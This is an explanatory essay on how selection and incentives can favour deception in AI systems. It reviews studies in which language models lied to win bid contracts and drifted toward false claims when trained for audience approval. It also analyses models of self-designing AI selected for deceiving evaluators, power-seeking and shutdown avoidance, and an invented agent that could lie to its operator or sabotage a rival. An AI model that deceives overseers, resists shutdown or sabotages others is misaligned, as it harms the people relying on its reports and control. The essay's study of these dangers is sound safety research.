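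Deceivers can persist if their disguise works less well as they become more common, perhaps because cooperators learn to recognise it. McNally and Jackson consider a simple version in which the chance of fooling a cooperator equals one minus the deceivers' share of the population. With the same payoffs, the population settles at half cooperators and half deceivers. Everyone averages 0.35, compared with 1 if all cooperated. An honest defector would average 0.15, so it can't invade.

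If the fitness penalty for deceiving doubles to 0.2, deceivers make up only about 32% of the population. If it falls below 0.05, they outperform cooperators in any mixture of the two, and cooperation collapses as before. Deception is therefore most destructive when the penalty is low, which is a reason for concern about agents that deceive in words, since lying takes little effort.

McNally and Jackson also compared 24 species of primates. They scored each species from 0 to 3 for whether its members form coalitions, share food and care for one another's young. More cooperative species had more records of deception, even after the researchers accounted for brain size and how much each species had been studied. Among free-living animals, an association this strong would arise by chance about 1% of the time. But the records were mostly anecdotes, so McNally and Jackson call the comparison initial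 support for their theory and not an authoritative test.

### Robots that evolved to signal

Researchers had already watched honest and deceptive signals evolve in robots. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano and colleagues evolved the controllers of small robots that searched for food and could emit light that the others could see. They varied how genetically similar the robots in a group were, and whether they selected groups or individual robots to reproduce.

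Robots readily evolved useful signals about food when group members were genetically similar and when selection acted on groups. When the robots were unrelated and selection acted on individuals, they evolved to mislead one another by lighting up away from the food, and their groups performed worse. This pattern is consistent with Hamilton's rule.

A follow-up by Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, found that competitors may hide information instead of lying. At first, the robots emitted light at random. Because successful robots gathered at the food, the light was brightest there, and others evolved to follow it. Selection then favoured robots that gave off less light near food. But the robots never hid the food's location completely. As the light became a poorer guide, suppressing it brought less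 benefit, and selection for doing so weakened.

### Language models bidding for contracts

*Evolving Deception* tests language models in the Bidding Arena, where they have a strong reason to lie. Two agents compete for a contract by describing what they can offer. Each has a private profile listing its real skills, costs and limitations. GPT-4o plays both the client, which sees only the bidders' statements, and an auditor, which compares those statements with the profiles and counts the false claims. Human experts agreed with the client's choice in 96% of sampled sessions and largely agreed with the auditor about which turns contained lies.

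In the paper's sample scenario, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge at least $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can honestly promise to meet both conditions, but the client is instructed to consider whether each bidder explicitly promised to do so. A bidder that lies about its price or schedule therefore has an advantage.

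After a session of five turns, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. The researchers let one of the two bidders do this in each of 50 scenarios, and repeated the experiment with six models. The table shows the results before and after rewriting when the original instructions neither allowed nor forbade lying:

| Model | Win rate | Sessions with a lie | False claims per session |
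|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 3.62 → 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 3.02 → 3.42 |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 3.54 → 3.78 |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 3.46 → 3.92 |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 3.26 → 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 3.06 → 3.54 |

When the instructions allowed lying, win rates rose from 0–12% to 24–56%. Lies occurred in 90–98% of sessions whether or not the instructions allowed them.

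The average win rate in the table rose more than sixfold, while the number of false claims grew by only about a tenth, so the agents probably did not win more often just by lying more. They may have told more convincing lies or made better pitches in other ways.

The win rates before rewriting are also hard to interpret. The client had to choose one of the two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100%. In the single-turn bids that supply the "before" figures, they never add up to more than 16%, and the paper doesn't explain why. For the same bids, it reports a much lower share of turns containing a lie than of sessions containing one, although the two shares should be identical when each session has only one turn. The sixfold increase may therefore be partly an artefact.

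### Steering agents towards honesty or deception

The researchers also compared three goals for the rewriting, using three models and 10 scenarios that allowed lying. With the neutral goal, agents reflected freely on how to do better. With the honesty goal, they read that being caught lying would ruin their reputation. With the deception goal, they read that strict truthfulness was a disadvantage and that winning mattered more than ethics.

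Agents with the neutral goal became more deceptive, and Gemini and Qwen both lied in 82% of turns. Kimi had a 90% win rate with the deception goal, but Gemini won every contest with the honesty goal. Agents with the honesty goal still lied in about 40% of turns, so Gemini's wins don't show that honesty worked. Gemini and Kimi also made more than five false claims per session under the honesty goal, compared with fewer than four under the neutral goal. The paper interprets the higher figure as greater rhetorical effort, but defines it as a count of false claims. The honesty goal seems to have concentrated the lies in fewer turns, so the experiment can't show how a truthful bidder would have done.

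*Evolving Deception* argues that deceptive strategies also transfer better to new situations. When the researchers tested strategies developed in one scenario on nine others, Qwen won all nine after deceptive rewriting and 67% after honest rewriting. The difference is about three contests, which could easily be chance.

The agents seem to have known they were lying. When asked to assess their own statements, those with the neutral or honesty goal recognised every lie the auditor found. Gemini and Qwen agents with the deception goal missed about 30% of theirs. One agent that admitted misleading a client described it as ordinary bluffing.

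### Is deception evolutionarily stable?

Agents lied in 84 to 98% of single-turn bids before any rewriting. Rewriting strengthened a tendency the models already had in this setting, although *Evolving Deception* presents evolutionarily stable deception as a product of competition.

The experiment could not show whether deception is stable in a population, meaning that a few honest bidders would not spread among deceivers. Each agent rewrote its instructions once, and the researchers did not copy successful bidders or remove unsuccessful ones. They tested only whether a single agent did better after revising its strategy, and even then the revised agents usually won fewer than half of their contests.

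The client's position matters even more, because it could not verify claims and never found out whether the winner delivered. It never suffered the equivalent of the 6-unit loss from following a false signal in the earlier example, so it had no reason to become sceptical. Real clients can ask for references, withhold payment and warn others. The paper acknowledges that the arena may not capture the long-term effects of reputation.

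A better test would let the client remember which bidders broke promises and avoid them. If nearly every bidder lied, one with a record of keeping its word would be valuable to the client, and honesty could spread from a few bidders. The result would depend on how long bidders kept the same identity, since a bidder that could return under a new name would escape its record.

### Training models to win approval

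The bidders changed only their instructions, but developers can also train a model on what an audience prefers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They wrote two versions of each, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular version. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

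After training with the variant, the models won between 50.5 and 57.5% of comparisons with their original versions. The table shows how often GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found problems in their messages before and after training:

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
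| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to remain truthful. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, which the product description had not mentioned. Populist rhetoric isn't necessarily deceptive, but the other increases suggest that optimising for approval can reward false claims even when no one asks for them.

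The absolute increases are less alarming than the relative ones. Disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled, but even then the judge found it in only 5% of them. Deception and success did not always rise together. Qwen misrepresented products more often but barely improved its sales, and Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation.

El and Zou also asked real people to compare Llama's sales pitches, and these people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The training clearly made the pitches more persuasive, but false claims could explain only a small part of the 6-point advantage over an even split, because the judge found misrepresentation in fewer than 3% of these pitches.

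The results also varied with the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, education, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Product misrepresentation and populism again rose by just under a fifth on average. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly less common.

These audiences, like the client in the Bidding Arena, saw only the messages. El and Zou point out that real users have outside knowledge and may penalise invented facts, but it is uncertain whether they would do so often enough. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) say it is an open question when societies of humans and AI systems will become vigilant and when persuasive but ungrounded claims will dominate.

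### Harris's model of self-designing AI

Harris considers what could happen if AI systems designed their own successors over many generations. His mathematical model formalises an earlier worry, raised by Dan Hendrycks and others, that selection among AI systems could favour harmful traits.

The model starts with one program, which designs various possible successors with different probabilities. These design successors of their own, forming an endlessly branching tree. Humans control a program's fitness, which is the computing resource its descendants receive, but not what it designs. A successor may have almost nothing in common with its parent, whereas an animal's offspring differ from their parent only by small mutations.

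Harris shows that fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, because if every program designed a successor worse than itself, the population would get steadily worse no matter how humans allocated resources. A program's own fitness is also a poor guide to its long-term success. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line has 3 members and B's has 2. After ten generations, A's line still has 3 members, but B's has 1,024.

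To guarantee improvement, Harris adds a condition he calls η-locking, which requires every program to have at least a fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. All descendants of a locked copy are identical to it, so a good design survives even if the other successors are worse. Locked copies of a design with a fitness of 5 multiply 1.25 times as fast as those of a design with a fitness of 4, which gives them more than a ninefold advantage after ten generations. Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit, locking makes the population's average fitness approach the highest value any design can reach.

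### When fitness adds capability and deception

Harris then supposes that human evaluators allocate resources partly for real capability and partly because a program has fooled them:

fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deception

Suppose capability can add at most 6 to fitness and deception at most 3. Fitness can reach 9 only when both are at their maximum. Since average fitness approaches 9, the population must become as capable and as deceptive as possible. Two locked lines show how quickly this could happen. If one has a fitness of 9 and the other is equally capable but honest, with a fitness of 6, the deceptive line grows 1.5 times as fast. Starting from equal numbers, it would be about 58 times as large as the honest line after ten generations.

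This result depends on capability and deception being independent. A deceptive program must be just as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor, and every combination of the two traits must be possible. Harris does not analyse what happens if deceiving reduces capability, but his theorem about total fitness still applies. Suppose programs could reach only three designs:

| Design | Capability | Deception | Fitness |
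|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Deceptive, somewhat less capable | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Deceptive, much less capable | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The deceptive design would take over, leaving humans with programs that were more deceptive and less useful than the honest ones. Honest programs would win only if deceptive ones lost more fitness through reduced capability than they gained by misleading evaluators. Similarly, in costly signalling, a penalty for deceiving keeps signals honest only if it is large enough.

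Harris also assumes that evaluators never become harder to fool. This is the main reason his conclusion differs from McNally and Jackson's, whose deceivers coexist with cooperators because their disguise works less well as they multiply. If evaluators learned from their mistakes, deception would add less to fitness as deceptive programs spread, and it might stop increasing well short of its maximum. But programs might improve their deception faster than people learned to detect it. Harris acknowledges that his model leaves out how humans and AI systems respond to each other's behaviour, as well as communication between programs and the merging of their code.

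### Rewarding results instead of impressions

Harris suggests two provisional precautions. One is to cap fitness. Without a cap, a new design might be so successful that its descendants outnumber everything before it, even if most of them are useless. If 10% of those descendants were locked copies and nearly all the rest had a fitness of zero, useless programs would make up almost 90% of the next generation. This could happen repeatedly as fitter designs appeared.

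With a limit and η-locking, such programs become a vanishing share of the population. That may not be enough, because a single badly misaligned program might cause a catastrophe. A limit also does not stop selection for deception, since the fitness in the example above never exceeded 9.

Harris's other suggestion, which deals with deception directly, is to base fitness on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. If evaluators' impressions don't affect how many descendants a program has, fooling them no longer raises its fitness. He warns that programs could still exploit flaws in an automated test, a problem known as reward hacking. An objective rule can also go wrong when there is no judge to fool, as the charge on tokens did in the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues.

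In the Bidding Arena, an objective rule might reward bidders for finishing the work on time and within budget instead of for winning the contract. A bidder would then gain nothing from a false promise unless it could also fool whoever inspected the work. The rule would be harder to apply to advice or political messages, because people may not discover for years, if ever, whether a claim was true.

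## How an objective is checked for incentives to deceive or harm

Paying bidders for finished work instead of won contracts removes one reason to lie, but a designer also needs a way to find the remaining reasons, preferably before training an agent. Some of these have nothing to do with fitness. For example, an agent that wants to prove theorems has a reason to acquire more computers and to avoid being switched off, because both help it prove more theorems. It helps to separate the dangers of goals in general from those that a fitness objective adds.

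### Why survival is useful for most goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. These systems would tend to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and prevent changes to their goals, among other things.

Bostrom (2012) called this idea instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that some intermediate goals increase the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi doesn't need to value its own existence to resist a shutdown, because it will calculate fewer digits if it stops running. More computers would let it calculate more digits, and it would often have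 a reason to eliminate anything that threatened it.

Bostrom also describes cases where this reasoning is weaker. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to do it, and competitors may already hold everything within reach. An agent that can duplicate itself may have little reason to protect any one copy if the others share its goal.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the claim for simple environments. Suppose an agent can either accept permanent shutdown or stay on and settle in state A or B. A reward function can assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown, A and B in six ways. Shutdown has the highest value in two of them, so staying on is optimal in the other four. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, staying on would be optimal for 99% of the possible assignments.

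Turner and colleagues show that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can choose the better of two gets 2/3.

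The shutdown theorem applies to optimal agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, in environments with a finite number of states. Trained systems are rarely optimal. The theorem also gives every reward function equal weight, although designers try to choose good ones, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, but they have not established when seeking power means taking it from someone else.

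### Doubts about power-seeking

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that the existing theorems assume too much about the agent's goals and environment. He uses a more general model, in which an agent with any ranking of outcomes maximises its expected utility, and concludes that power is useful for most goals. But it is often impossible to tell which of two options, such as money or allies, gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney thinks the usefulness of power predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about whichever one it liked best.

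A different objection is that agents don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that AI agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he argues that the leading arguments don't show this.

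Thorstad supports his view by asking GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer that had to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. This is fairly weak evidence, since a model's description of what it would do may not match what it does. In Masumori and Ikegami's starvation test, GPT-4o usually killed the other agent.

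Thorstad's bank example also depends on the agent having several goals. An agent that cared only about how many copies of itself exist would have no concern for fairness to hold it back. An LLM instructed to spread would probably keep some of the other values it learned in training, so his objection applies better to instructed LLMs than to agents trained from scratch on a fitness reward.

### What a fitness objective adds

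The agent calculating pi has a reason to survive, but it could accept shutdown if a faster machine took over the work. If the reward is the number of copies running, survival is the goal. Shutting down the last copy always gives the lowest possible reward, so we don't need to count how many reward functions make shutdown undesirable. Such an agent might still sacrifice itself for its copies, as the old agents did in the grid world of Abrantes and colleagues.

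A copy count also has no stopping point. An agent that has to fetch a cup of coffee is finished once the coffee arrives, but an agent scored on its number of copies always does better with one more, as long as there is a machine to run it on. Machines are limited, so rivals' copies take up space the agent could use, which makes a rival an obstacle even if it never threatens the agent.

### Tracing the paths to a reward

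An invented example shows how a designer could look for harmful incentives. An AI agent receives one point for each of its running copies. At the end of each week, it reports on its work to a human operator, who decides how much compute to give it. An honest report earns it three copies. A report that exaggerates the quality of the work earns five, or none if the operator catches the lie. The agent can also sabotage a rival that has six copies on the same network. This crashes three of the rival's copies and frees enough compute for two more of the agent's own, but the rival may retaliate by destroying four of the agent's copies.

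Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, describe a way of drawing such situations, called a causal influence diagram. It has one kind of node for the agent's decision, another for its reward and a third for everything else that matters, with arrows from causes to effects. In the example, two chains of arrows run from the decision to the reward:

- report → operator's belief about the work → compute allocated to the agent → number of copies
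- sabotage → rival's compute → compute available to the agent → number of copies

Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can change its reward by influencing that variable. The test is to imagine the variable changing as it would under a different decision, while the decision's other effects stay the same. Suppose the agent reports honestly but the operator reacts as if it had sent the false report. If the operator catches 10% of lies, the agent would expect 4.5 copies instead of 3. The operator's belief therefore affects the reward, and the agent can influence that belief.

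Everitt and colleagues prove that an incentive to control a variable is possible exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. The designer can therefore find candidates from the diagram alone. The agent would benefit from a larger data centre, but it has no incentive to control the centre's size if nothing it does affects the building budget. Extra copies raise the electricity bill, but the agent has no incentive to raise it because the bill doesn't affect the reward. The agent may still raise the bill as a side effect, so the test can miss harm that the agent causes without gaining from it.

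Everitt and colleagues use the method to redesign a system that recommends posts. If the system is rewarded for the number of clicks, its choice of posts can affect the reward by changing the user's opinions, and it may provoke strong emotions to make clicks easier to predict. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't increase the reward, as long as the model describes the user as they were before seeing the posts.

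### When lying and sabotage pay

A path through the operator's belief doesn't mean that the agent should lie. If the operator catches 90% of lies, the agent has a strong incentive to keep the operator's belief accurate. To see which way an incentive points, the designer needs numbers. If the operator detects a lie with probability p, a false report earns 5(1 − p) copies on average and an honest one earns 3, so lying pays when

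5(1 − p) > 3, or p < 40%

If the rival retaliates with probability q, sabotage changes the expected number of copies by 2 − 4q, which is a gain when q is below 50%.

A reward based on relative fitness would make sabotage much more attractive. If the agent's reward were its own copies minus the rival's, crashing three of the rival's copies would earn it three more points. Sabotage would then earn it 5 − 4q points, which is positive even if retaliation is certain.

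The threshold for lying also applies to programs that know nothing about the reward but inherit a habit of sending false reports. If the operator catches each program independently, the habit spreads when detection is below 40%. But if one detected lie destroys a whole family, selection can favour different behaviour from deliberate pursuit of the goal. Suppose detection is 20% and each week every family grows fivefold by lying or threefold by reporting honestly. After ten weeks, a lying family has only an 11% chance of having survived, but a surviving one is about 165 times as large as an honest family. An agent that maximises its expected number of copies should take this gamble, because lying produces about 18 times as many copies on average (11% of 165). Selection among a handful of families would more often than not leave only honest ones.

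### When a false report counts as deception

Even an honest report changes what the operator believes, so the designer needs a definition that separates deceiving from informing. Ward, Everitt and others proposed one in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it as three conditions: the deceiver intentionally causes the target's decision, the target has a false belief about some claim, and the deceiver doesn't believe that claim.

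Belief and intention are hard to observe in a machine, so the definition infers both from behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after seeing that the claim was true, and would have acted differently after seeing that it was false. It intends an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, it would be willing to switch to another policy.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a signaller is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. The signaller chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees this choice wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for the action that suits its strength. A weak signaller that honestly retreats is attacked and gets 1 point. If it defends, the opponent believes it is strong and doesn't attack, so it gets 2 points. If the opponent were certain not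 to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and get 3 points. It therefore defends with the intention of preventing the attack, and all three conditions hold.

The false report in the copy-count example is deception. The operator allocates five copies as if the work were excellent, and would have allocated fewer after seeing its real quality. The agent doesn't believe its own claim, and if it were guaranteed five copies whatever it reported, it would prefer the honest report, which carries no risk of detection. An agent that had miscalculated its results and believed them would not be deceiving the operator, even though its report would be just as misleading.

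The conditions can also be too broad, because they don't require the deceiver to have caused the false belief. Suppose the operator wrongly thinks a deadline is close and allocates extra compute after an honest report from the agent. If the agent knows there is no deadline and wanted the compute, it counts as deceiving the operator about the deadline, even though its report never mentioned one. A designer might reasonably want the agent to correct the mistake, but leaving it uncorrected is closer to withholding information than to lying.

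Sahbane and colleagues tested two ways of preventing deception. One trains the signaller as if its action couldn't affect the other player's decision. The signaller then learns to be honest in the game above. But in another game, the signaller knows a number that the other player has to guess, and it usually benefits when the guess is correct. Trained this way, it had no way to get a reward and learned nothing. The other method, called shielding, checks each new policy for deception and adopts it only if it passes. This produced the best honest policy in both games. But shielding needs a safe policy to start from, and it checks every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

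### Measuring harm against an alternative

Sabotage can occur without deception, so the designer also needs a definition of harm. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) measure harm by comparing what happened to someone with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action.

In a thought experiment, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are the same, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it. Compared with no treatment, it therefore harms 10% of patients, while the first treatment harms nobody.

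The second treatment also saves 40% of patients who would otherwise have died, compared with 30% for the first. Subtracting harm from benefit gives 30% in both cases, and an agent that maximises survival has no reason to prefer either. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract an extra penalty for harm:

adjusted utility = utility − λ × harm

λ (lambda) is the agent's aversion to harm. With λ = 1 and one point per survivor, the first treatment scores 0.8 and the second 0.7. In a model of dosing for a real drug, aripiprazole, a slightly lower dose than the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the benefit.

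The penalty requires a model of cause and effect, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Richens and colleagues prove that objectives based only on what actually happens can't replace the penalty in general. If people's preferences depend on both outcomes and the agent's action, then for any such objective, some change in the environment makes a needlessly harmful policy optimal, even if the agent retrains.

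The amount of harm also depends on what the outcome is compared with. If the default action is to leave the rival alone, sabotage that cuts it from six copies to three harms it by three copies. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead uses a default level of utility. If the designer set this level at three copies, the same sabotage would not count as harm, because the rival would still be at the default. Richens and colleagues argue that this definition sometimes finds harm where there is none and is too hard to compute for most machine-learning models.

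It also matters whose model supplies the alternative against which harm is measured. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to an AI system's internal model of the world. If that model is wrong, the system could cause little harm by this definition and still do a great deal of damage.

### Repairing the copy-count objective

The table shows how each possible repair would change the two thresholds. The harm penalty uses λ = 1. It counts sabotage as three units of harm to the rival and a successful lie as two units of harm to the operator, because the lie wastes compute.

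| Reward | Lying pays if detection is below | Sabotage pays if retaliation is below |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 40% | 50% |
| Copies up to a cap of 3 | Never | Never |
| Same cap, but the agent may lose copies later | 13% | 20% |
| Copies, with compute allocated by an objective test | Report has no effect | 50% |
| Copies plus half the rival's copies | 40% | 12.5% |
| Copies plus all the rival's copies | 40% | Never |
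| Copies minus harm | Never | Never |

Harris recommends limiting fitness, and a cap of three ends the gain from a fourth or fifth copy. But the agent may still have an incentive to protect the first three. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rival will later seize two of its machines. An honest agent's expected reward is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. A successful lie would give it two spare copies, so it would keep the full 3 points even after a seizure. If the probability of detection is p, lying has a higher expected reward than honesty when 3(1 − p) > 2.6, or when p is below about 13%. Sabotage that disabled the rival first would earn 3 points, or 1 after retaliation, so its expected reward is higher than honesty's when the probability of retaliation is below 20%.

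Bostrom makes a similar point about an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, if doing so had no downside for it, because each check makes success slightly more certain. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If any increase in the probability of success counts as promoting a goal, even a modest goal can justify endless precautions. A designer could discourage them by penalising the agent for using resources, so that a tiny gain in certainty would no longer be worthwhile.

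Harris also recommends objective criteria. If a test of the work determines the allocation, the agent's report no longer affects it, so the agent has no reason to lie in the report. But the test does nothing to prevent sabotage, and the agent can now gain copies by cheating on it. If cheating earns five copies when it succeeds and none when it fails, it yields more copies on average than honesty when the detection rate is below 40%, the same threshold as for lying. The reports also become less useful to the operator, because the agent has no reason to mention a fault that the test missed.

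Counting the rival's copies in the reward makes sabotage less attractive. If each of the rival's copies has weight w, sabotage changes the reward by 2 − 3w − 4q. Sabotage can never increase the reward once w reaches 2/3, which is the ratio of the agent's gain to the rival's loss, as in the robbery example with related agents. The diagram still contains a path through the rival's compute, but with a high enough weight this path gives the agent a reason to protect the rival, so a designer who looked only for paths might wrongly conclude that the repair had failed. Counting the rival's copies has no effect on lying, because the extra compute for a successful lie comes from the operator, not the rival.

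Like the simple cap, the harm penalty removes the incentive for both lying and sabotage, but only because it counts harm to both the operator and the rival. It would not stop the agent from harming anyone the designer left out. It could also fail if the designer chose a bad default action. For example, if the default were whatever the agent did last week, an agent already sabotaging its rival could continue without penalty.

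A large enough gain can also outweigh any fixed penalty. If a lie could gain 100 copies while wasting two units of the operator's compute, λ = 1 would hardly discourage it. Combining the penalty with the cap solves this problem in the example, because no lie can then score more than 3 points. The combination also removes the remaining incentive to lie or sabotage to guard against losses. A successful lie would score 3 − 2 = 1 point and sabotage at most 3 − 3 = 0, while an honest agent expects 2.6 points under the threat of seizure.

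### From the diagram to a trained agent

These calculations are reliable only if the designer's model of the task is accurate. If the agent could also persuade a technician to start extra copies, and the designer had left the technician out of the model, no repair to the operator's decision would remove that path. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires knowing the causal relationships and handles changing relationships poorly. Their theorems also cover only a single decision, so the designer has to treat a long series of reports as one choice of policy.

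Even a correct diagram shows what would be best for the agent, and a trained agent may do something else. If it never tried a false report during training, it could stay honest even when lying would earn it more copies. It might also misjudge its chance of being caught. If the operator catches 60% of lies but the agent acts as if the figure were 20%, it will lie even though honesty would earn it more copies.

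The operator could change the incentive and watch how the agent responds. Suppose the operator raises the detection rate from 20% to 60% and tells the agent. An agent that lied because lying earned more reward should stop. If it keeps lying, it may not believe the operator, or training may have left it with a habit that no longer depends on the reward. Changing the rewards without retraining the agent would not break such a habit.

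## Whether AI systems are in fact selected for selfishness

Few developers ask their systems to spread copies of themselves. But companies and users copy the AI systems that serve them well and abandon the rest, and this competition could favour harmful traits that nobody set as a goal. Researchers disagree about whether it will, and about how well people can protect themselves by deciding which systems survive.

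### Hendrycks's argument

In an influential paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning they will pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

Natural selection requires variation, retention of traits from one generation to the next, and differences in success. Hendrycks expects AI development to meet all three conditions. Users will adapt agents to different tasks and give them different limits, so agents will vary. Companies with weaker designs will copy stronger ones, so later agents will retain traits of earlier ones. Businesses and armed forces under pressure from rivals will adopt whichever agents work best, so some designs will spread while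 others disappear.

Selection could be fast, because its speed depends on the number of generations and software can go through many in an hour. Suppose one agent in a thousand belongs to a type that leaves 1% more copies than the rest in every generation. After 1,000 generations, that type would make up about 95% of the population. For humans, 1,000 generations take roughly 25,000 years.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will be selected for selfishness partly because agents with weaker constraints have more options. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when this seems profitable and safe. Hendrycks expects agents with weaker constraints to do better in general, and the most successful to deceive people, seek power and protect themselves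 from deactivation.

Extra options give an agent an advantage only if it gains by using them. Suppose a company gains 10 from breaking the law if it isn't caught and loses 190 if it is. An agent willing to break the law then has an advantage only if the authorities catch fewer than 5% of violations. Above that rate, an agent that judged the risk correctly would obey the law too, and one that underestimated the risk would do worse. Hendrycks's premise is therefore strongest where enforcement is weak. He expects oversight to weaken over time, because companies will cut it to save money once their agents have worked for months or years without needing correction.

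Selection has also produced altruism in humans and other animals, through kinship, reciprocity and competition between groups. Hendrycks argues that these mechanisms might fail to make AI agents treat people well. For example, under Hamilton's rule, kinship gives an agent unrelated to humans no reason to make sacrifices for them.

Hendrycks suggests designing agents' motivations carefully, constraining their actions and building institutions that encourage cooperation. But a developer who takes the first two precautions protects people only from its own agents, and Hendrycks expects that other developers' less altruistic agents will outcompete its own.

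### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but deny that selfishness follows. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how faithfully offspring inherit traits, how gradually fitness changes with small changes in design, and how far success depends on an individual's own traits instead of luck. Bacteria evolving drug resistance lie near the corner with the clearest examples of Darwinian evolution.

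Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more. AI developers choose variants with a purpose in mind and can redesign a system completely, so the selfishness of wild organisms is a poor guide to the systems they will produce.

Domesticated animals are a closer comparison. The website Human Progress defines domestication as human control over an animal's reproduction. Breeders don't usually breed dogs that have attacked humans, so dogs have become fairly safe to live with. House cats mostly choose their own mates and are only partly domesticated by this standard. In a later essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry says companies, regulators and consumers similarly favour AI systems that are obedient and helpful, sometimes to the point of flattery.

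He also objects to calling a trait "selfish" merely because it helps a system spread. Poodles became common because people liked fluffy dogs, and it adds nothing to say that poodle genes manipulated dog owners. An AI system that spreads because it is useful is selfish only in this empty sense. Hendrycks needs the stronger claim that selection favours systems that disregard people's interests.

Domestication does not rule out aggression, because breeders can select for it. Human Progress notes that people have bred some dogs, such as pit bulls and rottweilers, to be aggressive towards other animals but not towards their owners. A company could likewise select an agent that is loyal to the company and dishonest with its customers, since control over reproduction best protects whoever has it. Boudry accepts that such harms may occur, but attributes them to human intentions and compares them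 to the addictiveness of cigarettes. That matters for assigning blame, but the customers would lose just as much either way.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, which they call "going feral". If highly capable AI systems reproduced without human supervision and competed to survive, selection could make them selfish and dangerous.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed the argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. This closely resembles the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. The two sides mainly disagree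 about how close current AI development is to the ecosystem scenario.

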